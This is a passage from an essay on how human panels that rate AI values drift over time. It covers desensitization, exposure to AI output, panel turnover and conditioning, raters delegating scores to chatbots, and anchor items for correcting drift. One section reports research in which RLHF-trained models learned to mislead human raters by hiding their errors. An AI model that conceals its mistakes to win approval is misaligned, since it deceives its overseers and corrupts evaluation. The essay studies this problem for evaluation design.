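Feedback is the factor with the best experimental support. Raters who judge AI values often get none because nobody has a correct answer to give them, and the experiments suggest that these raters will widen what they call harmful. A developer may narrow it by inserting answers with expert labels and correcting raters who disagree with those labels. But Lyu and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and occasional corrections may have much less effect.

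The size of the drop in the share of harmful answers also matters. In the experiments, the share fell from a half or a third to 10 percent or less, so people had plenty of opportunity to notice. A fall from 10 to 2 percent is smaller in absolute terms, and a rater who used to flag one answer in ten might not notice it. Developers can limit the drop by replacing old prompts with harder ones that still provoke many harmful answers. The panel will then see about as much harm as before, and the category will be less likely to widen.

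The two effects probably depend on different periods of a rater's experience. In Levari's experiments, a few hundred judgments within a session were enough to move the cutoff, whether blue dots became rarer or more common. A widened category may therefore reflect mostly what raters have seen recently. Desensitization can last for days or longer, as Pillai and colleagues note from earlier research, and it may accumulate. Someone who has read harmful answers every week for two years is more likely to have become desensitized than someone who rates one batch a year. The occasional rater could still widen the category in one afternoon if harmful answers became scarcer during the batch.

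Desensitization may also depend on the kind of harm. If leniency comes from reduced anger, the effect should be strongest for answers that provoke anger, such as insults or cruel jokes. It should be weaker for an answer that gives a wrong drug dose in a neutral tone, because a rater identifies that error by checking a fact. A panel could then become more lenient about cruelty while its standard for medical errors stayed the same.

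## How familiarity with AI output changes raters' standards

Panel members also read ordinary and good answers, which may improve with each release, and they use AI at work and at home. This exposure may lead them to expect more of a model or to accept its habits as normal. The closest studies concern synthetic voices, machine translations and short tasks with language models. None had one panel rate AI values for a year or more, so applying their findings to judgments of honesty or respect for users is an inference.

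### Old voices beside new ones

Speech researchers often rate synthetic voices by their mean opinion score, the average of listeners' scores from 1 to 5. One regular test is the Blizzard Challenge, in which teams build voices from the same recordings. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) reports that most of the 15 entries in the 2013 challenge were much better than the benchmark systems.

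Nine years later, in *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had listeners rate the best 2013 system from each older technology again, along with four systems built with neural networks. The older systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013, a quarter of the distance from 1 to 5. The same drop on a ten-point scale would be more than two points, over three times the 0.6 that separated releases A and B.

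The 2022 listeners had lived through nine more years of improving synthetic speech than the 2013 listeners, and they also heard better voices within the test itself. The re-run cannot separate these two influences, but a later set of experiments shows how much the second can affect ratings on its own.

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, started from a test in which listeners had rated 187 systems from more than a decade, including recordings of real people. They ran four new tests with only the best 93, 46, 23 and 11 systems, using different listeners for each. In the original test, nobody had given any sample from the top 11 systems a 1, the lowest score. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s, and one system from 2011 lost 1.28 points.

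Cooper and Yamagishi attribute this to people's tendency to use the whole scale, whatever the quality of the material. In its most extreme form, the tendency would follow this rule:

score = 1 + 4 × (quality − lowest quality in the test) / (highest quality in the test − lowest quality in the test)

Suppose two voices have true qualities of 50 and 40 out of 100. Their scores then depend on what else is in the test:

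| Test | Range of quality | Score of the better voice | Score of the worse voice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 to 60 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Better voices added | 20 to 100 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Poor voices removed | 40 to 60 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Adding better voices to a listening test lowers the older systems' scores and brings them closer together. In Le Maguer and colleagues' study, the older systems kept their order, but a significant difference between two of them disappeared. Removing poor voices spreads the remaining scores out. Cooper and Yamagishi found two significant differences among the top 11 systems in the original data, and 25 when listeners heard those systems alone.

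Real listeners follow the rule only in part. Even those who heard only the best systems gave high scores more often than low ones, so they kept some sense of absolute quality. They also weren't simply stricter than the original listeners, because the best systems lost almost nothing and one gained 0.15 points. Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that the original ranking of the system with the 1.28-point drop was unreliable, but other voices dropped by as much as 1.05 and 1.11 points in the tests of 93 and 46 systems. The mix of systems in a test can therefore lower some scores by about as much as the older voices' scores fell between 2013 and 2022. The re-run is good evidence that scores depend on which other systems are in the test, but weak evidence that nine years of exposure changed anyone's standard.

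Le Maguer and colleagues later extended their work to four experiments. ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric* (2024), from the research centre where two of them work, reports that the presence of both better and worse systems affected scores. The researchers recommend methods such as MUSHRA, in which listeners hear several systems together with a reference recording and other fixed samples. Such methods may reduce the problem, but Cooper and Yamagishi cite an experiment in which MUSHRA scores changed with the mix of other systems even though the fixed samples stayed the same.

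A developer could easily make the same mistake with AI values. If a 2024 panel rates release A alongside that year's chatbots, and a 2026 panel rates release B alongside much better ones, B may score lower than A despite being an improvement. Something similar may have happened to Tacotron 2, a speech system whose published scores fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Cooper and Yamagishi warn against comparing these scores directly, because the listeners, sentences and training data differed, but they think stronger competing systems may partly explain the decline.

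### Two generations of translations, one group of judges

Asking the same people to judge old and new output during the same period removes the difference between panels. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues did this in *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?* (2014), using the best systems from the 2007 and 2012 rounds of an annual translation contest. Nearly a thousand online workers rated translations for seven language pairs on a 100-point scale. They scored fluency and, separately, how well each translation expressed the meaning of a reference translation. They saw one translation at a time, so no score depended on which other translations were on the screen.

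To find careless workers, Graham and colleagues damaged some of the translations, for instance by deleting a phrase. They discarded the ratings of the more than 40 percent of workers who did not reliably score the damaged versions lower.

Average fluency rose from 53.5 for the 2007 systems to 58.0 for the 2012 systems. But the contest's texts might also have become harder, so the researchers had a single current system translate both years' texts. It scored 64.1 on the 2007 texts and 58.2 on the 2012 texts. Since the system was the same, they took the difference as the increase in difficulty and added it to the improvement:

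gain in fluency = (58.0 − 53.5) + (64.1 − 58.2) = 4.5 + 5.9 = 10.4 points

For meaning, the same calculation gives 2.0 + 8.3, or 10.3 points. In both cases the correction is larger than the measured improvement, so the result depends heavily on whether the current system was a fair measure of the test sets' difficulty. If its builders had tuned it on old contest texts, for example, it would have done unusually well on the 2007 set and made the 2012 set look harder than it was. The correction also varied between languages. For English to German it was negative and cancelled the whole gain in fluency.

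A developer who replaces old prompts with harder ones could adapt this method by running one unchanged model on both sets and having the same panel rate the answers. The panel's severity would cancel out of the comparison. But Graham and colleagues measured progress only by the standard of the people they hired. Judges in 2007, having seen nothing better, might have scored the 2007 translations higher, and we cannot check this with their design.

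### Criteria that people discover while grading

A listener who gives an older synthetic voice a lower score may still have the same idea of what sounds natural, but people rating language model output sometimes change their criteria within an hour.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine professionals who work with language models as they developed automatic checks for GPT-3.5 Turbo's output. The model had to pick up to three well-known names out of each of 100 tweets and write a sentence about each. The participants marked outputs as good or bad, and the software chose the checks that best agreed with their marks.

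Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they discovered some of those criteria only by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For instance, two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which most of the entries were proper nouns.

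Relaxing "all" to "most" resembles recalibration, because the criterion stayed the same and only the passing mark was lowered. Adding a criterion is an extreme case of reprioritization, because it gives weight to something that had none before. Another participant came closer to reconceptualization, having to reconsider what a rule against hashtags was supposed to exclude because the model sometimes wrote "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike".

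The two participants who settled for "most" lowered their standard for the model, whereas speech listeners became stricter when the competition was better. Both shifts could happen in a panel that rates AI values. Once some models stop lecturing users, raters may become harsher on the ones that still do. If every model nudges users toward one option, raters may stop noticing the nudge.

One participant twice gave an output a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades, without believing the output was bad. Anyone looking at those grades would have concluded that the participant's standard was stable.

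The study had only nine participants, who spent at most 40 minutes on a task that was new to most of them. It isn't surprising that they refined their criteria at the start, and nobody followed them to see whether the criteria eventually settled. They also wrote their own rules, whereas panel members may have to apply someone else's. If raters practiced before their first real rating, some of the early changes would probably happen during practice, and one participant suggested that everybody look at 20 examples first. But practicing on answers from release A can't prepare raters for a kind of answer that first appears in release B.

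### Learning to recognize AI writing

Experience with language models also affects what people notice in a text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks...* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer paid nine people to read nonfiction articles and decide whether a person or a model had written each one. Five frequently used language models for writing, and the other four used them for other purposes or not at all. GPT-4o had written 30 of the 60 articles in the first batch.

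| | Frequent users | Others |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles recognized | 93% | 57% |
| Human articles mistaken for AI | 3–4% | About 52% |
| Average confidence (out of 5) | 4.4 | 4.0 |

The inexperienced readers did little better than chance but were nearly as confident as the frequent users. They treated any unusual word or neutral tone as a possible sign of AI writing. The frequent users knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", although Russell and colleagues had not trained them or told them which answers were right.

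The study does not prove that using ChatGPT made these people good at the task. After one of the first five readers scored almost perfectly, the researchers recruited four more with similar backgrounds. People who edit text for a living may read more attentively anyway. Still, a reader could hardly learn which words a model uses unusually often without reading a lot of its writing.

Raters' knowledge of AI writing can go out of date. In a later batch, the articles came from o1-pro, a more advanced model that none of the five raters had encountered before. Four of them did about as well as they had at first. The fifth, who had recognized 87 percent of the GPT-4o articles, recognized only 17 percent of the o1-pro articles, and none after the researchers told the model to make its articles sound more human.

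Russell and colleagues asked people to identify who wrote a text and did not ask them to rate its quality. But a rater who recognizes a stock phrase may well think less of it. For example, a panel member in 2024 might take it as a sign of respect when an answer ends by assuring the user that the decision is entirely theirs. By 2026 the same person may have read that assurance hundreds of times, often after an answer that pushed hard for one option, and may give it no credit.

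Raters could also spoil a test for drift by recognizing old answers. A developer who mixes stored answers from release A with new ones relies on raters not knowing which are which. Experienced raters may be able to date an answer by its wording and then judge it more leniently because of its age. Nobody in this study had to tell old models from new ones, so a developer would need to check whether the panel can before running the test.

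### Taking over a model's judgments

*How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants, which found that interacting with AI systems could make people's own judgments more biased. The effect was significantly larger than when people interacted with one another. Glickman and Sharot say this is because AI systems tend to exaggerate biases and because people regard an AI's judgments differently from a person's. Participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them, so asking panel members whether a chatbot has changed their standards would not be a reliable check.

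The Debrief, a news site, reports that people were less likely to be influenced when the researchers told them the decisions came from another person. It also quotes Glickman saying that an accurate AI can improve people's judgments. So a panel that moves toward a model's verdicts has not necessarily become worse at rating.

The danger for a developer is a loop in which the panel's labels train an automatic judge and the judge's verdicts influence the panel. Suppose the panel approves 4 percentage points more answers than it did originally. A judge trained on its labels exaggerates this lean by half, to 6 points. Panel members then see the judge's verdicts and move 30 percent of the way toward them, to 4.6 points. If the developer retrains the judge on the new labels each time, then:

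new lean = old lean × (1 + 0.3 × 0.5) = old lean × 1.15

After five rounds the lean has doubled to about 8 points. These numbers are invented, and the lean stops growing if the judge does not exaggerate or if people do not see the judge's verdicts.

In some studies of AI values, human reviewers see a model's scores before giving their own judgment. The three reviewers in *Seeking Human Security Consensus* checked scores that a language model had already given and revised fewer than 3 percent of them. The model may have been right nearly every time, but seeing its scores first may also have drawn the reviewers toward them. The researchers could have tested this by having some reviewers score the answers before seeing the model's scores. That would not remove the influence of chatbots the reviewers use outside the study.

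### When the answers become harder to judge

A panel's results can also become misleading even when the raters have not changed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2025) found that training models on human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), made their wrong answers harder for people to catch. In this training, a wrong answer that convinces raters earns the same reward as a correct one.

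Suppose a panel approves every answer in which it finds no error, and never rejects a correct one. Two releases are equally good, but the errors in release B are better hidden. The panel finds 70 percent of the errors in release A and 45 percent of those in release B:

| Per 100 answers | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong answers the panel catches | 28 | 18 |
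| Answers the panel approves | 72 | 82 |

Approval rises by 10 points, although neither the model's quality nor the panel's standard has changed. This is not rater drift, because the panel would still approve 72 of release A's answers if it saw them again. A developer who tested for drift by having the panel rate those stored answers in 2026 would find none, and would wrongly become more confident that the model had improved.

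A better test would give some raters more time, or the documents they need to check an answer. If those raters then find many more errors in release B but few more in release A, the answers have become harder to judge. For questions of fact, experts can also check a sample of the approved answers. Values are harder to check. An answer might describe three options fairly but leave out a fourth that the user would have preferred. A rater who has never heard of the fourth option will call the answer respectful, even if their standard for respect hasn't changed.

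Raters may also be less consistent when judgments are harder. Graham and colleagues observed in 2014 that the annual translation contests were reporting lower and lower consistency among their judges. They do not explain the decline, but one possible cause is that better systems make fewer obvious mistakes, so judges have to choose between nearly equal translations.

A persuasive model could also plausibly talk some raters out of an objection. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Getting someone to donate is different from winning a rater's approval, though, and people may be more on guard when they are judging an answer.

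Persuasive answers can make rating harder, and they can also change the rater's standards. If an answer defends its nudge so well that a panel member excuses that one nudge, only that answer gets a higher rating. If the member becomes convinced that nudging is generally fine, later answers will get higher ratings too, and so would the stored answers from release A. The panel has then drifted, and the developer would have to look at the model's argument to judge whether the member was misled or learned something.

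### Fewer people without experience of AI

To measure how familiarity changes standards, a researcher would ideally compare people who use AI with people who don't. Both groups would rate the same stored answers in 2024 and again in 2026:

effect of familiarity = change among users − change among non-users

If the users' average falls by 0.8 points and the non-users' by 0.3, familiarity accounts for 0.5. Subtracting the non-users' change removes the effect of anything that influenced everybody, such as a scandal in the news. This works only if the non-users stay unfamiliar with AI and otherwise resemble the users.

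Such a group is becoming harder to find. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in March 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. The second figure is only about one in seven people worldwide, so non-users are not scarce everywhere, but it excludes people who have used only other chatbots or who did not use ChatGPT that week. Developers often recruit raters online, where people who have never tried a chatbot are probably much rarer than in the world as a whole. Those who still avoid chatbots may do so because they distrust AI, and their standards could change for reasons that don't apply to other raters.

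Non-users also encounter AI through other people. *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* (Teixeira, Shergill and Laban, 2026) argues that habits people form with language models spread into their dealings with one another. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, notes that phrases from chatbots and predictive text increasingly appear in daily conversation, and that language models can in some cases shape how people think about morality. Neither source measures how much this has changed anyone's standards. If it has changed non-users' standards, comparing them with users will understate the effect of familiarity. For example, if indirect contact with AI caused 0.2 points of the non-users' 0.3-point fall, familiarity would account for 0.7 points of the users' change, not 0.5.

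Researchers can still run an experiment in which a random half of a panel uses a new assistant every day for six months, and both halves then rate the same answers. This would measure the effect of additional use among people who already know chatbots. If most of the change in a person's standards happens early, as some of the experiments on repeated wrongdoing suggest, the two halves might hardly differ. A developer could then wrongly conclude that familiarity had never mattered.

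Hiring new raters would not restore the 2024 standard. Someone who joins the panel in 2026 may well have been reading AI answers for three years, even if they have never rated one.

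## What happens when panel members leave and are replaced

A developer has to hire new raters anyway, because some members of the 2024 panel will have left by 2026. Departures alone can move a panel's average, even if no member's scoring has changed. Suppose 100 people score the same stored answer. Thirty strict members give it a 5 and the other 70 give it a 7, for an average of 6.4. Over two years, 15 of the strict members and 7 of the others quit. The 78 who remain give the same scores as before, but their average is 6.6.

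Hiring replacements can enlarge such a movement or hide it. If the panel stays the same size, it consists of stayers and leavers in 2024, and of stayers and joiners in 2026:

2024 average = share who stay × stayers' 2024 average + share replaced × leavers' average

2026 average = share who stay × stayers' 2026 average + share replaced × joiners' average

Subtracting the first line from the second gives:

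change in panel average = share who stayed × their average change + share replaced × (joiners' average − leavers' average)

In this example, 60 percent of the panel stay and become 0.2 points more lenient, while the joiners score 0.5 points below the people they replace:

| Scores for the same stored answers | Share of panel | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers | 60% | 6.80 | 7.00 |
| Leavers, then joiners | 40% | 6.80 | 6.30 |
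| Whole panel | 100% | 6.80 | 6.72 |

The net change is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.5, or −0.08. The panel's average looks almost stable to the developer, although most members have become more lenient and the newcomers are considerably stricter. If the next newcomers score the same as the people they replace, nothing will offset any further leniency among the members who stay.

Some of the change in a panel's average severity is due to chance. If raters' severities have a standard deviation of 1 point, replacing 40 of 100 members at random typically moves the average by about 0.09 points. Replacing 160 of 400 typically moves it by about 0.04 points.

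In the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey that produces the official US unemployment rate, higher response rates among older members recently offset lower rates among new ones. A government shutdown cancelled the October 2025 survey, and the share of households that responded was almost 5 percentage points lower in November than in September. By February 2026 it was 0.61 points above its earlier trend. Miller and Pitts (2026), in *More than Missing Data*, found that households recruited after the shutdown were still responding less than expected, while those recruited earlier were responding more. If the earlier recruits had kept to their own trend, the overall rate would have been 0.36 points below its trend.

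### Who leaves

Panels can shrink quickly. In the kidney experiment by Keswani and colleagues, 1,227 people passed the attention checks, but only 132 (11 percent) completed all five sessions.

Other online studies have kept many more people. *Intervals, Incentives, and Individual Habits*, an experiment with 1,798 people on Prolific, varied both the pay and the time between five sessions. When sessions were a week apart, 80 percent of participants completed all five, compared with 50 percent when sessions were four weeks apart. Higher pay made no significant difference. In *Retention of participants recruited to a multi-year longitudinal study via Prolific*, 254 of 331 people returned for a second survey on vaccination after about a year. Nearly everyone still active on Prolific came back, so most of those who didn't return had stopped using the platform rather than refused.

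The people who stay are not a random selection. In the first of these studies, experience on the platform was the strongest individual predictor of staying, and in the vaccination study older people and women were more likely to return. A panel may therefore become older and more practised each year. Giving the remaining young people more weight will not help if the young people who left were more easily offended than those who stayed.

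The most important question is whether people leave for reasons connected with what the panel measures. People do leave for such reasons in the Current Population Survey. In a 2021 working paper, Cai and Baker found that people who were unemployed or outside the labour force were considerably more likely to be missing from the next interview. After adjusting for this and for people the survey fails to cover, they estimated that the survey understates the unemployment rate by about 0.7 percentage points. On a panel that rates AI values, the equivalent would be a member who quits because the harmful answers are upsetting.

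Researchers often check for selective departure by comparing dropout rates across conditions. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of persuasion in spoken conversations with an AI, lost about 29 percent of its participants in a single session, which the researchers attributed mainly to technical difficulties. Dropout did not differ significantly among the four conditions, though the result was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.064). Similar dropout rates help protect a comparison between conditions, but they do not show whether the people who left would have answered like those who stayed, which a developer needs to know when comparing 2024 results with 2026 results.

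The retention studies do not settle this either, because they measure who stays and not how the leavers judged. But a developer can easily check its own panel by comparing the scores that leavers and stayers gave the same answers while both were on the panel. If the leavers had been 0.5 points stricter, the developer would know that it had lost stricter raters and roughly how much stricter they were. This check misses people whose standards changed shortly before they quit, because they left no ratings under the new standard.

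### Where the replacements come from

New members can differ from earlier ones even when the developer recruits them from the same source. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a study of paraphrases in news interviews, recruited annotators on Prolific in several rounds. The later recruits passed fewer quality checks during training and took longer. The researchers could not explain this, and for later studies they recruited everyone at once, which a developer that needs raters for several years cannot do.

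Changing the source of recruits can cause a bigger jump. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* compares responses to the same 2024 survey about AI from a nationally representative sample and from people on Prolific. The Prolific group closely matched the census on age and sex, but was more educated, more liberal and more experienced with AI. It also saw less risk in AI and had less moral concern for AI systems, even after controls for demographic differences. A developer that replaces members of a representative panel with Prolific recruits could therefore end up with a panel that worries less about AI, even if each recruit matches the person they replace on age, sex and education.

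New raters also need time to settle. The classroom observers described earlier drifted most noticeably in their first days, so a developer could have new raters practice for a few weeks before counting their scores.

### How taking part changes later answers

Members who stay on a panel may answer differently because they have taken part before, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. In a rating panel, it can come from repeated exposure to harmful answers or from learning how the questionnaire works.

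The Current Population Survey, which interviews about 60,000 households a month, offers an unusually large test. Each household takes part for four months, has eight months off, and then takes part for four more. In any month, an eighth of the households are having their first interview, another eighth their second, and so on. Each of these groups should represent the whole country, so all eight should report about the same unemployment rate.

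In the US Current Population Survey, households new to the panel report more unemployment than those that have been interviewed many times. According to Krueger, Mas and Niu (2014), in *The Evolution of Rotation Group Bias*, the unemployment rate in the first half of 2014 was 7.5 percent among households in their first interview and 6.1 percent among those in their eighth. The official figure was 6.5 percent. The gap grew from 0.5 points in the late 1970s to 1.0 points in 2009–2013.

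Selective departure could produce the same pattern, so Krueger and colleagues separated people who gave a valid answer at all eight interviews from people who missed at least one. Their averages for 1994 to 2014 imply approximately these rates:

| | First interview | Eighth interview | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present at all eight | 5.5% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Missed at least one | 9.0% | 7.4% | 8.0% |
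| Everyone | 6.7% | 5.8% | 6.1% |

People who missed interviews were much more often unemployed, which is evidence of selective departure. But the unemployment rate also fell by 0.7 points among people who never missed an interview, and departures can't explain that drop.

Researchers disagree about the main cause. In *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Studies*, Halpern-Manners and Warren (2012) compared people's answers over time, and with the answers of people at other stages of the rotation. They concluded that taking part lowers reported unemployment, mainly because people become more likely to say they have left the labour force. They ruled out two other explanations: people leaving the panel, and the switch from visits to telephone interviews.

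Krueger and colleagues put more weight on nonresponse. The gap jumped when the government redesigned the survey in 1994, and they calculate that a simultaneous rise in nonresponse could account for up to 45 percent of the jump. They also found a considerable gap among people who had just become unemployed and had not been asked about job hunting at the previous interview. Canada's survey interviews households for six consecutive months and shows no such gap, so repeated interviews do not inevitably cause one. Canada's nonresponse was also just under 5 percent in 2005, which is low and fits their explanation. The British survey fits it less well, because it has a much lower response rate than the American one but a smaller gap. Nonresponse and conditioning probably both contribute, in proportions that depend on how each survey works.

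How often people have been interviewed hardly affects whether they say they have a job. Most of the American gap comes from whether jobless people say they have looked for work in the past four weeks, which leaves more room for interpretation. Judging whether a nudge is "harmful" leaves raters even more room. Raters may also learn which ratings make extra work for them. If every flag opens a box asking for an explanation, a member may gradually stop flagging borderline answers.

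People who answer a survey repeatedly do not always learn to take shortcuts. *Panel Conditioning in the U.S. Consumer Expenditure Survey* tested whether people report fewer purchases once they realize that each one triggers more questions. Among 10,416 people who took part four times, answer quality did not decline and tended to improve.

Questions about attitudes are closer to ratings of AI values. In 2006, the General Social Survey, which asks Americans about subjects such as abortion, religion and crime, began interviewing the same people up to three times, two years apart. In *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, Halpern-Manners (2013) compared the 2008 answers of people who had joined in 2006 with those of people who had just joined. He concluded that conditioning could affect a wide range of attitudes and reported behaviour. The later journal version, *Panel Conditioning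 in the General Social Survey* (Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche, 2017), makes the more cautious claim that conditioning affects answers to at least some questions.

In a separate experiment, Halpern-Manners questioned people again after either a month or a year. Conditioning tended to be stronger when the surveys were close together, and when questions concerned past events that are hard to recall on the spot. But the Prolific experiment found that short gaps keep more people in a study, so a developer who runs monthly rather than annual sessions might keep more panel members but also change their answers more.

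### Three ways to run a panel for five years

A developer can keep the same people, recruit new ones every year, or replace part of the panel on a schedule. For the comparison below, the panel has 400 members and the rotating version replaces 80 of them each year, after five years of service:

| | Fixed panel | Fresh sample each year | Rotating panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can identify | How the same people's scores change | How new groups of people judge each year | How stayers change, and how newcomers differ from experienced members |
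| Main cost | Keeping people for five years | Recruiting and training 400 people a year | Recruiting and training at least 80 a year, and a more complicated analysis |
| Typical chance difference between two successive years | 0.08 points | 0.14 points | 0.09 points |
| Likely failure | A small, practised group remains | A change in the source of recruits looks like a change in standards | A missed year or a new procedure breaks the links |

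The chance differences come from this formula:

standard error of the change = √(2 × variance of scores / number of raters × (1 − share in both years × correlation))

The table uses an invented correlation of 0.7 between the same person's scores in successive years, and the same standard deviation of 2 points as the first example of two panels. Keeping the same people reduces the error because a strict person is strict in both years, so their strictness mostly cancels out when the years are compared. The fixed panel's error of 0.08 assumes that nobody leaves. If the panel loses 23 percent of its members each year, as the vaccination study did over one year, only about 108 of the original 400 will remain after five years.

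Even a panel that kept everyone would gradually stop representing the public. *Health in Germany* describes a national health panel that plans to add a new sample every two years because migration, births and deaths change the population. A fixed panel also has no newcomers to compare its members with. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, an Austrian study of voters with up to 23 rounds of questions, had no independent fresh samples, so its researchers tested whether people who had completed more rounds gave worse answers, such as failing attention checks. This is a reasonable substitute, but people who complete 23 surveys may have been unusually conscientious from the start.

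Recruiting a fresh sample of raters each time avoids the effects of serving on the panel, though not the effects of using chatbots at home. It suits a developer who wants to know what the public thinks each year. But if the average rating falls, nobody can tell whether individuals have changed their minds or the platform has attracted different people. Every rater is also new, so their ratings have not yet settled.

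A rotating panel can separate these explanations. In 2026, its newcomers and its second-year members rate the same answers in the same week. A difference could come from experience or from selective departure, because the second-year members chose to return. The developer can wait until 2027 and repeat the comparison using only the 2026 newcomers who came back. Everyone in both groups will then have returned at least once. Halpern-Manners's approach likewise needs at least three rounds of overlapping panels. Researchers can also use newcomers to check a particular finding. *Socialized to (Dis)trust?* repeated its analysis of stable trust in institutions with 823 recent recruits to a Dutch panel and found no sign that long membership had caused the result.

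Another advantage of fixed terms is that some members leave because their term is up, not because they dislike the work. If the mix of new and experienced members on the panel also stays the same, the effect of experience can cancel out of comparisons between years.

That cancellation depends on how experience affects the scores. Krueger and colleagues recount Bailar's 1975 argument that a constant effect in points cancels out, and Solon's 1986 reply that a constant percentage effect does not. Suppose experience makes the panel flag 10 percent fewer answers. If the true share of harmful answers falls from 10 to 5 percent, the panel reports a fall from 9 to 4.5 percent. The reported drop in points is too small, but the panel is right that the share has halved. If the effect of experience grows over the years, as the gap in the American survey did, even the relative change will be wrong.

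Rotation also makes a missed round harder to make up for. The Current Population Survey did not run in October 2025, so statisticians cannot calculate year-over-year changes for that month or for October 2026. A rotating panel of raters has a similar weakness over long periods. Only 80 of the 400 members serve in both the first and the fifth year, so comparing those years depends mostly on ratings from the years in between.

 

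Switching designs partway through is also risky. *Health monitoring at the Robert Koch Institute* reports early signs that people in poorer health became more likely to take part when Germany's public health institute replaced telephone surveys with a panel. A developer who switches should run both designs side by side for at least one release.

### Raters who hand the task to a language model

A rater can also be replaced without leaving the panel. If a member starts pasting the answers into a chatbot and submitting its scores, the chatbot is doing the rating under that member's name.

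*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 30 to 40 percent of crowd workers relied on language models to produce text. It also cites a 2025 study in which 34 percent of Prolific participants admitted using language models for open-ended questions. People may under-report this use because it could cost them their pay.

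Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60 percent had noticed it. These figures don't measure how many workers used language models, and some of the researchers who hadn't noticed any use may have missed it. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

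The researchers who noticed language model use mostly did so because the writing resembled AI text or the work was completed suspiciously fast. Only five of the 44 used automatic detectors, which become much less reliable when someone paraphrases the text. Common precautions included warnings, attention checks and disabling copy and paste, but these reduce language model use without eliminating it.

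These findings concern written answers, and the share of people who delegate numerical ratings may differ. Choosing a number takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so people have less to gain from delegating it. But delegated ratings would be harder to detect because they have no writing style to examine.

Even moderate delegation to chatbots could look like drift. If 10 percent of members have chatbots do their scoring in 2024 and 35 percent do in 2026, and the chatbots score answers 0.8 points higher than people do, the panel's average rises by 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.2 points, even though no person's standards have changed. Agreement between members may also rise, because many of them are now consulting similar models. An update to a popular chatbot could shift all of its users' scores on the same day. Some members might be using the release they are supposed to judge.

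A developer could ask members to explain a few scores in a live conversation, or have some of them rate under supervision and compare the results with their usual scores. It could also look for members whose scores match a particular chatbot's unusually closely. A close match is only grounds for suspicion, because a person may share the chatbot's opinions or have absorbed them through everyday use. Dismissing everyone who agreed with the chatbot would itself cause selective departure and leave a panel that disagrees with the model more than the public does.

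## Using repeated items to detect and correct drift

The developer in the opening example could not explain the rise from 6.8 to 7.4, because the 2024 panel had rated only release A and the 2026 panel only release B. Suppose the developer now mixes release A's stored answers in with release B's new ones, and the 2026 panel gives the old answers an average of 7.2:

| | 2024 panel | 2026 panel |
|---|---|---|
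| Release A's answers | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| Release B's answers | – | 7.4 |

Nobody has changed release A's answers since 2024, so the panel must have become 0.4 points more lenient toward them. The rest of the rise belongs to the model:

improvement = (7.4 − 6.8) − (7.2 − 6.8) = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2

Two thirds of the apparent progress came from changes in the panel, and even the remaining 0.2 is uncertain. If each of the 2026 averages has a standard error of 0.1, as in the opening example, the standard error of their difference is about 0.14, and the true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.5. The developer can narrow this range by having every rater score answers from both releases, because a strict rater will then lower both averages.

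The 6.8 isn't needed to compare the releases, since 7.4 − 7.2 also gives 0.2. The 2026 panel has rated both and slightly prefers the new one, so a developer who only wants to compare them by today's standard can ignore the 2024 scores. Those scores are needed to measure how far the panel has moved and to estimate how the 2024 panel would have rated release B. That estimate is 7.4 − 0.4, or 7.0, and it assumes that the panel has become more lenient by the same amount toward the new answers as toward the old ones.

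This assumption can easily fail. Suppose half of release A's answers lecture the user and half nudge the user toward one option, and the panel has softened only toward lecturing:

| Kind of answer | 2024 score | 2026 score | Shift | Share of release A | Share of release B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lectures | 6.4 | 7.2 | +0.8 | 50% | 10% |
| Nudges | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 | 50% | 90% |

The stored answers still rise from 6.8 to 7.2 on average. But release B rarely lectures, so leniency has raised its score by only 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08. The 2024 panel would have given it about 7.3, an improvement of 0.5. The improvement is 0.2 by the 2026 panel's standard. A developer who subtracted 0.4 from every 2026 score would also get 0.2 and mistake it for the improvement by the 2024 panel's standard. Measuring the shift separately for each kind of stored answer prevents this mistake, provided that release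 A gave enough answers of every kind.

### Trend rescoring in a national school test

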